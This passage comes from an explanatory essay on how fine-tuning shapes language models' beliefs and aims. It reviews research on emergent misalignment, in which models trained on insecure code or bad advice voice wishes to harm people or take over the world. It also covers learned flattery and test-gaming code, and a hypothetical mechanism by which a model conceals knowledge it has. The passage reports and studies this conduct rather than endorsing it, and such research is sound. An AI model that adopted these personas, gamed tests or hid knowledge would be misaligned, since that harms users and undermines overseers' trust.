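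Two other findings suggest that networks sometimes share facts more widely than good prediction requires. *Social Priors* (2026) notes that models can adopt claims even when the training documents mark them as false, whereas a good predictor would learn that the documents' authors reject them. And without the added web pages, the models that Slocum and colleagues trained tended to bring up the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found a bias towards the implanted topic in the activations. Using fewer documents or adding unrelated text reduced this bias but also affected how well the model learned the fact. Some of the apparent spread may therefore come from a general bias towards the trained topic, which would spread a habit just as widely.

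### Truthful answers on unrelated topics

In 2023, Joshi and colleagues instead kept the facts needed for the test out of the training data. They fine-tuned Alpaca, an early assistant model, on 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA, the collection about popular misconceptions. They trained one copy to give true answers and another to give false ones. To show how much practice at answering questions would help, they trained two more copies on TriviaQA and MS MARCO, two ordinary question-and-answer collections. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers to the 164 remaining questions.

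| Fine-tuned on | According to an automatic judge | According to people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% |

No fact could have carried over from the training questions to the test questions. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help to answer whether one day's weather is evidence about the climate. Alpaca must already have stored much of what it needed for the true answers, and training changed which kind of answer it gave. Training on a fifth of the questions matched the effect of training on all of them. Joshi and colleagues conclude that training moved the model towards a truthful persona it had already learned, much as their small arithmetic model computed both answers and gave one or the other depending on the agent.

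They also offer a less interesting explanation for part of the gain. Many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could improve just by learning to say "no". Results on a separate set of 83 questions about misconceptions make this a serious possibility. Training on true answers raised truthfulness there only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 30.7%, so the fall is better established than the rise. Under either explanation, the experiment provides little evidence about whether true beliefs have a special place in the world model. It does show that a model can change its answers to many factual questions at once without learning any new facts about them.

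### Old names for birds

Some groups of authors share a period or style, which truthful people as a group do not. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. Marks and colleagues report that the model then also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct between 1876 and 1889. A person who uses those bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century, and so to give the older number, even though the names themselves imply nothing about the number of states.

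This result favours the objection. Modern writers agree on the number of states as much as on the height of the dam, yet when the model's manner changed, so did its stated belief. When a model played a believer in chakras, its answers about general facts barely changed, but a character from another century would dispute many more facts than a believer in chakras would.

Still, to give this answer, the model had to combine what it had learned from many authors, connecting the bird names with a period and the period with a number of states. Once a predictor has inferred when an author wrote, it can use its knowledge of history to work out much of what the author would believe, as ToMnet did with its agents' mistakes. It can use the same knowledge for authors from different periods, even though their beliefs differ.

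An answer of 38 states also doesn't show that the model's weights had lost the modern number. Light fine-tuning on historical voices hardly changed the results of the truth probes that Sturgeon and colleagues used, but their more thorough character training made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often, with an increase for all 15 characters. So fine-tuning can produce anything from a superficial imitation to a model that rejects modern knowledge fairly consistently, and a single answer about the number of states could come from either.

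### Insecure code

The best-known experiment of this kind concerns aims. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply containing a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model's answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report the original rates as 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 preregistered questions. The lower figure is a better estimate of how often the model behaved this way.

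In a control experiment, the user explicitly asks for insecure code, for example for teaching. Training on essentially the same replies then doesn't make the model broadly misaligned. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained with the educational requests still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained with the original requests. The broad misalignment in the original experiment therefore came from something that unrequested flaws suggest about the person who wrote them, rather than from the habit of writing flawed code.

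The control doesn't remove the effect entirely. When the researchers added the sentence "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" before the conversation, the educational models gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the untrained model given the same prompt gave none. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also found that several common remedies can leave the misalignment in place under particular prompts. These models had tied the new aims to a context, as one would expect of a predictor that infers an author's aims from the text.

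Training on other kinds of bad behaviour has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set produced broad misalignment. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice also caused misalignment, even though a reward is a number and contains no text to imitate. In its written reasoning, one such model took on what it called a "bad boy" persona.

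To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each active on only some texts. They fitted it to text from GPT-4o's original training and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. In the original training text, this feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. Fine-tuning on a further 200 examples of good behaviour removed the misalignment caused by insecure code.

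Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains and domination. The models had apparently learned how villains talk and what villains want from text prediction, before any fine-tuning. This agrees with the claim about goals, since the weights stored many people's aims and a little fine-tuning changed which ones the assistant expressed.

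The effect is well known but does not appear reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein replicated it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on secure or insecure code and had them complete 240 sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, gave significantly worse completions after insecure code than after secure code in both of two training runs. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping early often avoided the problem. Wen and colleagues found that the effect also varies with the checkpoint at which fine-tuning begins.

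### What sort of person would write this?

Marks and colleagues explain these experiments with the persona selection model. To predict how training on an example will change the assistant, they ask what sort of character would give the example's reply to the request. They expect the assistant to become more like that character.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with a 98.9% probability that the assistant is honest and competent, 1% that it is careless, and 0.1% that it is malicious. We then train it on code that careless and malicious programmers write equally often and honest, competent ones almost never write. This nearly rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two at a ratio of ten to one. The probability of malice rises to 0.1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 9%, which is about ninety times what it was. Malice becomes more likely even though the examples don't favor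 it over carelessness, because they eliminate the alternative that had made both unlikely.

The same reasoning applies to the control. An honest and competent teacher would also write flawed code if a student needed an example, so the requested flaws aren't evidence against that character.

Marks and colleagues argue that the context can also supply evidence through plain statements. They cite an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." The training text contained no examples of Pangolin answering in German, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. It had learned a fact about a character, which changed how the character behaved. Implanting a belief is therefore not always separate from implanting an aim, because the facts a world model stores include people's aims.

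Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong for the evidence to claim that fine-tuning only reweights characters the model already knows, as in the calculation above. If this strict version of the account were right, a villain would give different answers from the old assistant, but the underlying world model would not change.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested something close to this by applying their truth probes to models that had become misaligned through training on bad medical advice. In Llama 3.3 70B, false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them moved 0.28 of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. Lighter training on historical characters had moved the characters' beliefs less than a fifth as far. When a user challenged 390 false statements from many subjects, the misaligned model defended 56% of them, compared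 with 35% of ordinary truths. It also reasoned from the false statements 82% of the time. A character model trained on the same amount of data changed less on all these measures, so the extra training doesn't explain the difference.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a persona, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. Aims and beliefs would then be changing together in the model's representations as well as in its answers. But the beliefs that changed most were about atrocities, and scores for neutral subjects changed little. Some of the apparent change in belief may be a change in values, since endorsing a tyrant is largely a value judgement and assistants may use one direction in their activations for both approval and agreement. This can't explain all of it, because denying that a massacre happened is a factual claim. The results suggest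 that a model whose aims change also adopts the beliefs that people with such aims tend to hold, but keeps its beliefs about neutral facts like the height of a dam.

### Does a new habit stay with its persona?

In the insecure-code experiment, researchers train and test the same persona, the assistant. The claim about goals also implies that an aim taught to one persona shouldn't spread to others. OpenAI encountered a counterexample when it rewarded a "nerdy" persona for metaphors about creatures, and its chatbot began to mention goblins in conversations where they didn't belong.

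Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, turned this incident into an experiment. They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four habits: mentioning goblins, flattering users, reasoning briefly, and writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They taught each habit under 15 different system prompts, which gave 120 trained models. For each one, they compared how often the habit appeared under the prompt used in training and under other prompts:

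narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

If a model mentions goblins in 90% of the answers it gives as a playful character and in 20% of its other answers, the narrowness is 70 percentage points.

The habits spread furthest when the training persona resembled the model's default assistant. Zhao and colleagues measured this resemblance before training by comparing the activations that each prompt produced on the same 10,000 web texts. A persona's distance from the default correlated with the narrowness of the habit at 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. Making a persona more like the default also made habits spread further. When they first trained the model to answer under a playful prompt much as it would by default, flattery then taught under that prompt had a narrowness of 5.6 points instead of 26.0. The narrowness of the goblin habit fell less, from 61.9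 to 51.3.

Zhao and colleagues infer that the default persona influences the model's behaviour in every other role. An aim taught to a distant character mostly stays with that character, as the claim predicts, but an aim taught to the assistant can spread to every character. This exception may come from post-training, since a base model doesn't play an assistant by default. None of the four habits they studied is a factual belief. Researchers could compare facts and habits directly by repeating the experiment with the height of the dam in place of the goblins. If the model has a single world model, the fact should spread from any persona, even a distant one.

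How far a trait spreads also depends on the trait. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users on one topic, then measured the same behaviour on others. The two rates followed roughly the same line in all five models once they had converted each rate with the inverse of Φ, the bell-curve function used earlier for utilities:

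Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

With α = −0.5 and β = 0.5, for instance, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe home repair advice 50% of the time. For flattery, α was close to 0 and β close to 1, so models flattered about as often on new topics as on the trained one. Unsafe advice spread less, so models seem to treat it as depending partly on the subject, whereas they seem to treat flattery as a trait of the whole person.

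Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the limited spread of misalignment counts against explanations in terms of personas. They measured how far prompts were from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be less evil the further the prompt was from the data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Simply telling a model to be evil produced no such decline. Rewriting the training examples as code instead of advice, or the reverse, cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%, even though the content was the same. In one model, removing the direction associated with insecure code made a version trained on bad medical advice more misaligned.

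These findings fit poorly with a model that has become a single malicious author in every context. They fit a mixture of authors better, because a predictor should then produce malicious text mainly where the context resembles what the malicious author wrote before. But ordinary generalisation from similar examples would produce the same decline without personas, so the decline is no evidence for the persona account. The control with requested insecure code is much better evidence, because the replies there are nearly identical but reveal different things about the writer.

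### Goals that prediction did not supply

If post-training works by selecting a persona, that could explain why assistants have fairly steady preferences and base models don't seem to. Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters the network has already learned, because this is a simple way to fit the new data. Post-training also refines the chosen character, since no character in the pretraining text was exactly like the Assistant.

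Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this explains. They describe a range of views about whether there are goals outside the persona. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a role it could drop. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals of its own. An intermediate view is that post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. If developers rewarded a model for keeping users engaged, this mechanism could keep selecting whichever character held the user's attention, even if none of the characters had that goal.

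Such a mechanism could make a model deceptive without a deceptive persona. In their example, a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob, whose denial would be honest, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the facts would still be in the weights, and the goal of hiding them would belong to neither persona.

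The evidence doesn't settle which view is right. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude models text that wasn't formatted as a conversation, the models usually continued it much as a base model would, which counts against a strong hidden agent. But in the coin-flip test, the assistant's preferences affected the human's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also always changed the subject instead of continuing a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, although no assistant was speaking. Either the network had acquired the Assistant's preferences itself, or the other authors it predicts had taken on the Assistant's traits.

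Marks and colleagues think that much longer post-training could give a model goals that no author in its training text had. They reason that goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a persona, because networks that begin with random weights can learn to win at chess through reinforcement alone, without imitating human games. They also report that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and that, in their experience, the persona account didn't become less useful for predicting how assistants behave.
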